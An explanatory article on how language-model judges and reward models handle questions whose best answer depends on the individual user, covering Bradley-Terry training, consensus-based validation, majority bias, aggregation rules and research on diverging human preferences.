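# Limits of language models as judges when the correct answer depends on the individual

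## What a model judge does, and what changes when the right answer is personal

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a great deal of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers constantly have to decide which of two answers is better, either to rank models on a benchmark (a standard test) or to train a model to give better answers. Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this work to other language models. A model in this role, called a judge, receives a question and one or more answers and returns a score or a choice.

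Developers usually check a model judge against the pooled opinions of several human raters, which makes sense when a question has one best answer. When the best answer depends on who is asking, the judge has to find out the person's criteria and then apply them. These two tasks are easy to confuse, but a model can apply written criteria well and still have no way to tell which criteria a given user holds.

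*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difficulty from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four raters. The question is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other leaves the matter to personal preference in 53. Raters disagreed about which was better. If two users, Ana and Ben, asked this question, the long answer would be better for Ana, who likes to see every consideration before deciding, and the short one for Ben, who finds lists tiresome and wants two or three sentences.

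### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or grade answers, known as an LLM judge. LLM judges do much of the scoring on benchmarks of open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set one up. In pairwise comparison, the model sees a question and two answers, and names a winner or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a mark, such as a score out of ten. Reference-guided grading adds a model solution to the prompt. Pairwise comparison requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows (6 models make 15 pairings, 100 make 4,950), while single marks can miss small differences between answers. A reference can help a lot. On ten math questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong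 answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. But nobody can write a reference for the necklace question without first choosing between Ana and Ben.

A reward model is a model that developers train to score answers, so that the scores can train or steer another model. A scalar reward model takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, with no explanation. Its training data are pairs in which a human or an automatic check has marked one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question:

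P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the training rule that follows from this, which is to adjust the network to minimize the average of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). This pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rule does not require absolute scores. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both would change no prediction. The gap between the long and short necklace answers is therefore the same for Ana as for Ben, because the formula has no term for the user.

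Reward models have three main uses. In best-of-N, a model writes N answers, say 16, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use scores to filter training data. A bad reward changes what the model later writes, whereas a bad verdict in a benchmark leads to a wrong estimate of how good the model is.

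A generative reward model writes out criteria or reasoning before it gives a score or verdict. The model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a question and any number of answers, writes principles, critiques each answer against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. It can repeat the process several times and add up the scores. The model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes a rubric (a list of criteria), decides for each criterion whether A wins, B wins or they tie, and then gives an overall preference. Generative reward models are also used in production. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative one guided by rubrics for tasks that a simple program cannot check. The model being trained does the judging itself.

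Anyone can read a written criterion such as "keep it brief" and change it, but choosing the right criterion remains the hard part of the problem of Ana and Ben. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time with no principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%, and for the smaller Gemma-2-27B it rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. A judge in use has no answer key to filter with, so these gains show how much good criteria would help if it had them. The written criteria also don't always explain the verdict. Chen and colleagues rewarded a model from the Qwen3 family mainly for reaching the right overall preference. Its accuracy on overall preference rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to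 54.3%. They conclude that such a model can pick a winner first and then write criteria to fit.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) treats prompted judges and scalar reward models as approximations of a single function q*(x, y), the quality of answer y to question x. A judge of this form is user-blind, meaning that it receives the question and the answers but no information about the person asking. To return different verdicts for two users who ask the same question, it would need the user as a third input.

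### How developers check a judge

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the normal procedure for validating a model judge. Several people rate each item, and the developer combines their ratings into one label, usually by majority vote or average. The developer then scores the judge on how well it matches this label, which is called a consensus ground truth.

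| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | The judge's verdict and the pooled label | Raters vote short, short, long, so the label is "short"; a judge that outputs "short" scores a match |
| Accuracy on chosen and rejected answers | The judge's scores for a better answer and a worse one | The chosen answer gets 2.1 and the rejected one 1.4, so the judge is correct |
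| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | Judge and raters each call 90% of answers safe and agree on 85%; chance alone gives 82%, so kappa is 0.17 |
| Rank correlation | The order in which judge and raters place the answers | Raters give 6, 7 and 9, the judge 3, 4 and 6; the correlation is a perfect 1, though no mark matches |

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It can fall well below the raw agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, points out that if a judge is always too strict by the same amount, its scores can still correlate highly with people's. Such a judge may disagree with people about who passes.

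Malik and colleagues used a harder accuracy test in which only one of four answers is correct, so guessing scores 25%. They also included questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should rank every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer over another. The correct answers to these questions are still the same for everyone.

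These numbers mean little unless we know how much people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) states the usual standard, which is that a judge is reliable when it agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves. Human agreement varies widely with the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where people marked answers for accuracy, kappa between them was 0.801. It was 0.268 for the open-ended comparisons in MultiPref and 0.389 for a similar dataset, HelpSteer2 (Zhang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, so the comparison is rough). When human agreement is this low, a judge can meet the usual standard while disagreeing with many of the raters.

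A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues made LLM judges respectable. It had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' answers to 80 questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 and a human rater picked the same winner 85% of the time, and two human raters did so 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The well-known figure of "over 80% agreement" therefore excludes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs. Two correct answers that differ mainly in length are more like the closely matched pairs, where irrelevant features such as the order of the answers may also affect a judge's verdict.

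### Three reasons for a split vote

Suppose the raters split three to one over a pair of answers. A developer needs to know why they disagreed before deciding what to do, but can't tell from the vote count alone.

One possibility is that a rater made a mistake. If the short necklace answer had added that gold tarnishes and silver does not, it would be wrong for Ana, Ben and everyone else, and a rater who missed this would have made a mistake. Pooling the raters' judgments is the right remedy for such mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

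People may also differ in taste or values, as Ana and Ben do, in which case adding raters does not help. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines a population in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. If raters split the same way on the necklace, with 60% on Ben's side, the consensus label is "short". A user-blind judge gives the same verdict for every user. "Short" is right for the 60% who agree with Ben, "long" is right for the 40% who agree with Ana, and a tie is right for neither group. The judge therefore does best on this question by choosing "short", which is right for only 60% of users but scores 100% against the consensus. The errors for the other 40% appear only when a developer scores the judge against personal ground truth, meaning the verdict of the individual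 for whom the answer is meant.

Third, the right answer may depend on facts about the user. If Ana has $40 to spend, an answer that recommends solid gold is bad advice for her, whatever she thinks of its length, and any sensible person who knew her budget would agree. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Is coffee good for you?", where an answer that praises coffee's antioxidants may be unacceptable for someone with a health condition such as hypertension. The user's expertise matters too, since a good explanation of antibiotics for a biologist may be useless to a child.

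Facts about the user can change a judge's verdict considerably. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model, OpenAI's o3, rate its safety. With no information about the user, o3 rated the advice 5 out of 7, or safe. When told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of debt, isolation or chronic illness, it rated the same advice 3, or somewhat unsafe. Kempermann and colleagues did not validate o3's ratings against those of experts, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

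Malaviya and colleagues found that facts about the user can reverse a ranking. Model judges compared answers from GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, which had seen only the bare questions. The judges preferred Gemini's answers by 53% to 39% when they too saw only the questions, but preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46% when they were also given invented details about the user. Human raters, who judged a much smaller sample, preferred Gemini's answers in both cases. The problem extends to ordinary benchmark questions. In a sample of 3,580 queries from five datasets used for benchmarking, GPT-4o classed 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information.

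Guerdan and colleagues add that a rating form that allows only one choice creates disagreement, because raters who find both options reasonable must still pick one. The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues hints at this too. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Some had presumably made a slip or deferred to GPT-4. Others seem to have kept their choice while accepting that a different one was reasonable.

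### Whose verdict counts

If Ben reads both necklace answers and picks the short one, his choice is a first-person label. If a stranger reads that Ben is a 34-year-old nurse and guesses which answer he would pick, the guess is a third-person label. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) draws this distinction and treats first-person labels as the gold standard. When the right answer depends on a fact, such as Ana's budget, a well-informed stranger can often judge as well as the user. When it depends on taste, the stranger needs evidence of that taste, which a job title may not provide.

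Many preference datasets fall in between. The MultiPref raters gave their own opinions, but mostly about answers to other people's questions. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, collects first-person labels on a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 knew nothing about the voters but matched 87% of their votes with ties excluded and 64% with ties included. This is evidence that a user-blind judge can often pick the reply a user prefers. But the site was then comparing GPT-4 with much weaker models such as Dolly-12B, and Ana and Ben would probably have voted the same way in many of those comparisons.

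Third-person labels are cheaper, but they can make a poor answer key. Dong and colleagues tested them on 300 items from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions with the respondents' own answers. Three crowd workers read a respondent's profile and guessed which of two answers that person had given. Their majority guess was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4's guess 62.3%, where chance would be 50%. GPT-4 nearly matched the crowd workers, but a benchmark that used their majority guesses as the key would have been wrong on more than a third of the items.

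## Why judges trained on pooled preferences give the majority's answer

On the necklace question, a user-blind judge does best by always choosing the short answer, because 60% of users prefer it. The same reasoning covers any pair of answers. Suppose a share p of users prefers answer A, the rest prefer B, and the judge picks A with probability q. The judge has no information about the user, so q is the same for everyone, and its expected accuracy against personal ground truth is

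accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If a fraction p of users prefer answer A and the rest prefer B, a judge that can't tell the users apart and picks A with probability q has an expected accuracy of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For a fixed p this is linear in q, so the judge is most accurate when it always picks A if p is above one half and always picks B if p is below. Its maximum accuracy is therefore max(p, 1 − p). If 60% of users prefer the short necklace answer and 40% prefer the long one, a judge that picks the answers in those proportions would be right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A judge that always sided with the majority would be right in 60%, so a developer who selects for accuracy will keep that one. A more capable model can't exceed this maximum because it still lacks information about the user.

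The 60% average hides the fact that the judge is right 100% of the time for users like Ben and 0% of the time for users like Ana. Imagine 100 users who each compare ten pairs of answers, with a 60/40 split on every pair. If the same 40 users are in the minority every time, the judge is always wrong for them and always right for the other 60. If the 40 are chosen at random for each pair, the judge is right about six times out of ten for everyone. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, whether it is averaged over all comparisons or over users. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to look at how accuracy is spread across users, or average within each group before averaging the groups, which in the first case gives (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

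Some developers of personalized reward models now report such figures. *P-GenRM* (2026), which presents a generative reward model that adapts to the user, reports 65.3% accuracy over all samples and 65.2% when every persona group counts equally, although the groups differ greatly in size. *PAFO* (2026), however, found that all three personalized methods it examined on a dataset called DSP were much less accurate for minority preference styles than for majority ones. An average over groups can also reveal only gaps between groups the evaluator defined.

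### What a reward model learns from a split vote

A reward model favors the majority's answer because of how it is trained. Suppose 100 raters compare the two necklace answers and 60 choose the short one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the model learns to predict "short" with probability 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Any system that keeps the higher-scoring answer will then keep the short one for every user, and training a language model to maximize the score will make such answers more common. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the loss is lowest at the observed share and describes the standard reward model as equivalent to majority voting. However, the fitted probability still records the size of the majority, and this information is lost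 only when the system picks the higher score. Some reward models output a distribution of scores, which keeps more of the information, but a verdict still requires picking one winner.

The same work proves that the pooled estimate always lies closer to the majority's preference. Suppose Ben's group chooses the short answer 95% of the time and Ana's group chooses it 5% of the time. With a 60/40 split, the pooled probability is 59%, which is 36 points from Ben's group and 54 from Ana's. The pooled model describes a smaller minority even less accurately. With an 80/20 split, the pooled probability is 77%, which is 18 points from Ben's group and 72 from Ana's.

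Real datasets seldom contain 100 votes on one pair, so a reward model has to generalize from similar pairs. If raters generally prefer shorter answers, the model will presumably score shorter answers higher in general.

### When the majority and the average disagree

The majority's answer can fail to serve users best even on average, because votes show which answer people prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose Ben's group mildly prefers the short answer, but that answer leaves out something important to Ana's group. In the table, the gap is the utility of the short answer minus that of the long one, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model.

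| Group | Share of users | Gap | Chance of choosing "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | 60% | +3 | 95.3% |
| Ana's | 40% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.6 on average | 57.3% |

The mean utility gap between the short and long answers is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.6, so the long answer gives users more utility on average. Yet they choose the short one about 57% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices scores it 0.29 higher. This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. Someone with a gap of −6 already chooses the long answer almost every time, so a gap of −60 would hardly change how often it is chosen. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) says that the pooled fit constructs a "mythical" user whose utilities best explain everybody's choices but may not match any real user's.

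With more than two possible answers, the pooled fit can even favor one that few people want. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, build on earlier work to show that, with enough data, pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count. This is the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. In their example, three equally common types of user want a summary:

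| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons because two of the three types prefer it in each pairing. The pooled fit therefore ranks it first. Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion.

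A Borda count also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user disagree about two answers, and raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even though no user's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Borda count put the third of four options first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. Average utility favored the fourth, "not at all likely". The Borda winner changed with a modest change in how often each option appeared as the alternative.

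Targeting the average assumes that a utility gap of 6 means the same for one person as for another, which a skeptic may deny. Shirali and colleagues offer a technical argument for this target. Adding 10 to all of Ana's utilities, like adding a constant to a reward model's scores, would change none of her choices. It could change which answer is best for the worst-off user, but not which has the highest average. They prove that only weighted averages always pick the same answer after such shifts, and equal weights are the natural choice. This shows that other targets need information that comparisons don't contain, but not that people's utilities are comparable.

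### Recovering the average from votes

More votes of the usual kind won't solve the problem. In the population in the necklace table, 57.3% of single votes go to "short". The same is true of a population in which everybody has a small gap of +0.29 in favor of the short answer, so no one could tell the two populations apart using one vote each from a million anonymous users. But the better answer on average is "long" in the first population and "short" in the second.

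Gölz and colleagues work out how much this can cost. Let utilities run from 0 to 1 and let β measure how sharply people's choices follow them. If each user supplies only one comparison, then for any method there is some population on which the best achievable average utility exceeds the method's by a factor of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

For β = 5 the factor is about 2.5, so for the least favorable population the method attains at most 39% of what is possible, however many users take part. The method may do much better for ordinary populations.

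*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes a repair that adds an assumption about how tastes vary. When a model scores many pairs using shared features, and those features follow a bell curve, the ordinary fit amounts to a weighted average of users' tastes. A user who chooses A with probability c on a pair has a choice variance of c × (1 − c), and the user's weight is this variance averaged over pairs. The fit therefore gives heavy weight to users who are torn and very little to users with strong preferences. On the necklace pair, the variance is 0.045 for someone in Ben's group and 0.0025 for someone in Ana's.

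The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with a count of prediction errors, where an error is a vote in which the chosen answer did not get the higher score. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less than average by the same amount. With symmetric tastes, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Because the error count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to train on directly, in practice they use a smooth approximation.

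The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini using summaries of real people's survey responses. Across 43,834 pairs of answers, the standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference about 12% of the time, and the sign estimator 8%. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorted users into a few clusters and fitted a reward model to each, even though that method used information about which votes came from the same person. These results are encouraging because the data did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption, but the simulated people differed only mildly, by 10 percentage points on average in their chance of choosing a given answer.

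The sign estimator fails in the necklace example. Ben's group lies 3.6 above the mean gap, Ana's lies 5.4 below it, and the groups differ in size, so tastes are not symmetric. On a single pair, the estimator picks the majority's answer, "short", as the ordinary fit does.

Another approach is to ask the same person more than once. If users in the necklace table voted twice on the pair, independently, 94% would give the same answer both times, compared with 51% in the population where everyone has a gap of +0.29. Two votes per user are enough to distinguish these populations, but other populations produce the same distribution of answers over two votes and differ only at three votes, or at ten. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that in general any method needs on the order of log(1/Δ) votes from each sampled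 user on the same pair for the same task, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right.

The obvious procedure, which estimates each user's gap from their votes and averages the estimates, can need on the order of 1/Δ² votes per user because it caps each estimate at the largest possible gap. If a user's true gap is at that maximum, chance can lower the estimate but not raise it, and averaging over more users doesn't remove the error. Dividing Δ by ten multiplies the number of votes this procedure needs per user by about 100, but adds only a fixed number for the best methods. One of these methods draws a random number of votes for each user. In simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 votes per user on average, although a few users had to vote many more times.

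The theory assumes that repeated votes are independent, but someone who sees the same two necklace answers again will probably remember the first verdict. Existing data also contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that an early 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Linking even a few votes to the same rater can still help. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction that needs only two comparisons from each rater.

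All these methods aim for the single answer that is best for the population. If they succeed on the necklace question, the judge picks "long" for everyone. Users then do better on average, but the judge is right for only 40% of them, so a developer who measures accuracy will think the judge has become worse.

### How validation favors the majority

This conflict matters because the usual checks score a judge higher when it agrees with the majority. A prompted LLM judge may never have trained on pooled votes about necklaces, but a developer who compares candidate judges using pooled labels will choose the one that best predicts the majority.

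*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether a model can replace human raters. The test explicitly rewards agreement with other raters, which favors the majority's answer. It needs at least three raters and about 50 to 100 rated items. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and the omitted rater agree with the remaining raters, giving the model a small allowance for being cheaper. The model passes if it wins this comparison, by a statistical test, against at least half of the raters. This improves on a plain comparison with majority labels because it takes account of how well each human would have done.

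They also prove that when the score is accuracy, the ideal judge always predicts the majority vote, and that this judge matches or beats every rater on every item. Suppose five raters vote short, short, short, long, long. If the test leaves out a rater who chose "long", three of the other four chose "short", so the judge agrees with three of them and the rater agrees with one. If it leaves out a rater who chose "short", the judge and the rater tie because they gave the same verdict. The rater left out can never win, because removing a minority voter shrinks only the minority. For numerical ratings, the ideal judge predicts the mean.

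Calderon and colleagues recognize that this is a poor fit for subjective tasks. They suggest giving more weight to items that a single rater flags, or to raters from minority groups, and call for other methods that treat disagreement as useful information. Their test does at least get harder to pass when raters disagree. None of the six models they tried with a plain prompt, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed on expert comparisons of chatbot conversations, where two experts agreed 66% of the time.

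The choice of label can change which judge a developer selects. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they selected using standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for comments that could reasonably receive more than one rating.

### The case for pooling

One good argument for pooling is that individual votes are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user with a gap of +1 in favor of the short answer still picks the long one 27% of the time, so a single first-person label is an unreliable guide to that user's taste. If 90% of users have a gap of +1 and the other 10% have a gap of −1, guessing each user's taste from one vote of their own is right 73% of the time, while assuming that everyone agrees with the majority is right 90% of the time. Even someone who voted for the long answer has a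 77% chance of belonging to the group that prefers the short one. With a 60/40 split, guessing from the user's own vote is right more often (73%) than assuming the majority's preference (60%). Pooling is a sensible starting point when most people agree and the judge has little evidence about the individual, but it loses its advantage as either condition weakens.

Some disagreement also comes from unclear instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each classified the same political texts from written instructions, without discussing difficult cases. When they rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Treating the original disagreement as three personal points of view would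 therefore have been largely mistaken. This applies only partly to preferences. An instruction to prefer the shorter answer would also bring Ana's and Ben's labels into agreement, but only by overriding Ana's preference.

Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a judge should mark the claim that gold never scratches as false, even if a user would like to hear it. A common standard also makes a system easier to audit, since an outsider can check one set of verdicts more easily than a separate set for each user.

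Gârbacea accepts much of this but still argues that models should learn personal preferences. She cites Arrow's 1950 theorem that no way of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the conditions don't carry over directly to reward models, and concludes only that every rule for pooling preferences involves a choice of values. In the necklace table, for example, the majority rule and the average give opposite answers from the same people. She also notes that people differ in several ways at once. If 60% of users share the majority's taste on each of three unrelated matters, such as length, formality and technical depth, only 22% share it on all three.

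She answers the objection that today's models already satisfy most users by arguing that those users have never seen the alternative, and that overall satisfaction can conceal a badly served minority. She addresses the worry about common standards with what she calls bounded personalization. Style, length and level of expertise may vary freely with the user, and answers on value-laden topics may vary with safeguards in place, while factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people stay the same for everyone. This division is reasonable, but her claim that personalization would help minorities without making the majority worse off depends on the system inferring each user's preferences correctly. If it guessed wrong about Ben, he could lose the short answer that a user-blind judge would have given him.

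Even a safety standard that is the same for everyone can require the judge to know who is asking. Everyone may agree that a judge should reject dangerous advice, but the ratings that Kempermann and colleagues collected suggest that whether advice is dangerous can depend on who receives it.

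## How judges behave when people disagree

A user-blind judge has to give Ana and Ben the same verdict, but it could still signal that people are likely to disagree by declaring a tie or giving the two answers nearly equal scores. A developer could then set the pair aside or find out more about the user. Zhang and colleagues, who supplied the necklace question, found that an LLM judge names a winner about as often when raters disagree as when they agree.

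### What people disagree about

The test required datasets that keep every rater's label, and few did. Public preference datasets usually had one rater per pair or gave only a pooled label, and the HelpSteer2 team had removed pairs with high disagreement before release. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and published them. In MultiPref, four raters per pair had said which answer was better, and whether slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters per pair had scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

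A pair of answers is diverging, or contested, when its raters disagree about which is better. This excludes pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Contested pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to find out why raters disagreed, and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so each column in the table adds up to more than 100%.

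| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which of two poems or stories is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
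| Safety | Whether the content is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer is wrong, and how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that errors in the answers, which raters can easily miss, contribute to disagreement in only 14% of contested pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity or the interpretation of an unclear request influence more than 75%. These figures depend on their own reading of the answers, since they did not ask the raters for reasons. Three of them independently labeled 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the exact set of causes had a kappa of just under 0.6.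 Their method probably also understates carelessness, because random clicking leaves no trace in the answers, and a reader looking for a cause will attribute the disagreement to verbosity if one answer happens to be longer.

### Verdicts on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then gave pairs from both datasets to an LLM judge, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks chatbots. The judge could name a winner or declare a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner.

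| What the raters did | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was less likely to name a winner when most raters saw a tie, so it had some ability to recognize similar answers. But on MultiPref it was as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. The HelpSteer2 result is less clear. The judge named a winner for contested pairs at a rate between those for agreed pairs and ties, but it was again fully decisive on the pairs that divided raters most. The samples are small. The MultiPref test set has 127 agreed pairs and 178 contested ones, so chance could hide a true difference of about ten percentage points.

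Reward models behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, and measured the probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher. For a model trained on majority labels from MultiPref, that probability averaged 79% on agreed pairs and 80% on contested ones. Training on every individual label, which should teach the model how large each majority is, lowered the averages to 67% and 66% but left them nearly equal, presumably because the model had not learned to tell from the text which pairs divide people. On HelpSteer2, training on all labels gave 72% for agreed pairs and 68% for contested ones, a small difference in the right direction.

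Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when preferences are likely to diverge. This is debatable, since the judge would give up the accuracy it could gain by siding with the majority. The more serious problem is that a bare verdict of "short" on the necklace question doesn't show whether the raters split four to none or three to one, so a reader can't tell whether it would hold for nearly every user or fail for a quarter of them.

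### Refusals and clarifying questions

People sometimes disagree about whether a model should answer at all. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic built to study harmful requests. On contested pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and declared a tie in the rest.

When both answers were refusals, the judge clearly favored some kinds over others. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of their comparisons with refusals that did not. Those that proposed some other solution won 74%, and those that criticized the user's request or values won 65%. Refusals that plainly stated the model's inability to comply won only 22%. These features probably overlap with length, since offering help takes more words than simply refusing, so the figures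 can't show which feature affected the judge's choices.

Zhang and colleagues object that such a judge penalizes a model whose developer has chosen a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users would think it should. Raters disagreed about every one of these pairs, so a benchmark that almost always favors one view turns a choice of policy into a difference in measured quality, even if a policy this cautious arguably deserves to lose some comparisons.

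The judge also scored clarifying questions low. Zhang and colleagues used replies from Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to requests that were too vague to answer directly. Replies that covered several possible readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. The two sets of replies may differ in other ways, so the 1.5-point gap is only a rough measure of the penalty for asking.

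This result matters for personal answers because asking is the simplest way for a model to find out whether the user is Ana or Ben. When a judge scores one reply at a time, its score can reflect the delay a question causes but not the better answer it makes possible. If developers use such scores as a reward, they will probably train models to guess instead of asking.

### A reward with a mean and a variance

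Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts disagreement along with quality. It gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely opinions of the answer vary. The model treats each rater's opinion of an answer as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation.

1. For a pair of answers, the model predicts the difference between one rater's two opinions. The difference follows a bell curve with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B). The correlation ρ allows for the fact that a rater will tend to score similar answers alike. During training, Zhang and colleagues set it from the share of raters who called the pair a tie.
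2. Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the rater calls a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 the rater slightly prefers A, and above 1.5 the rater significantly prefers A. The same cut-offs with a minus sign apply to B.
3. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of raters who give that label.
4. Training adjusts the network until the predicted shares match the actual ones as closely as possible, using every rater's label.

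Suppose the short necklace answer has a mean score 0.3 higher than the long one, and ρ is zero. If both answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the model predicts that 46% of raters prefer the short answer, 35% prefer the long one, and the rest call a tie. If both have a standard deviation of 0.3, it predicts 32% for the short answer, 3% for the long one and 65% for a tie. A scalar reward model would score the answers 0.3 apart in both cases, even though raters are divided in the first case and most have no preference in the second.

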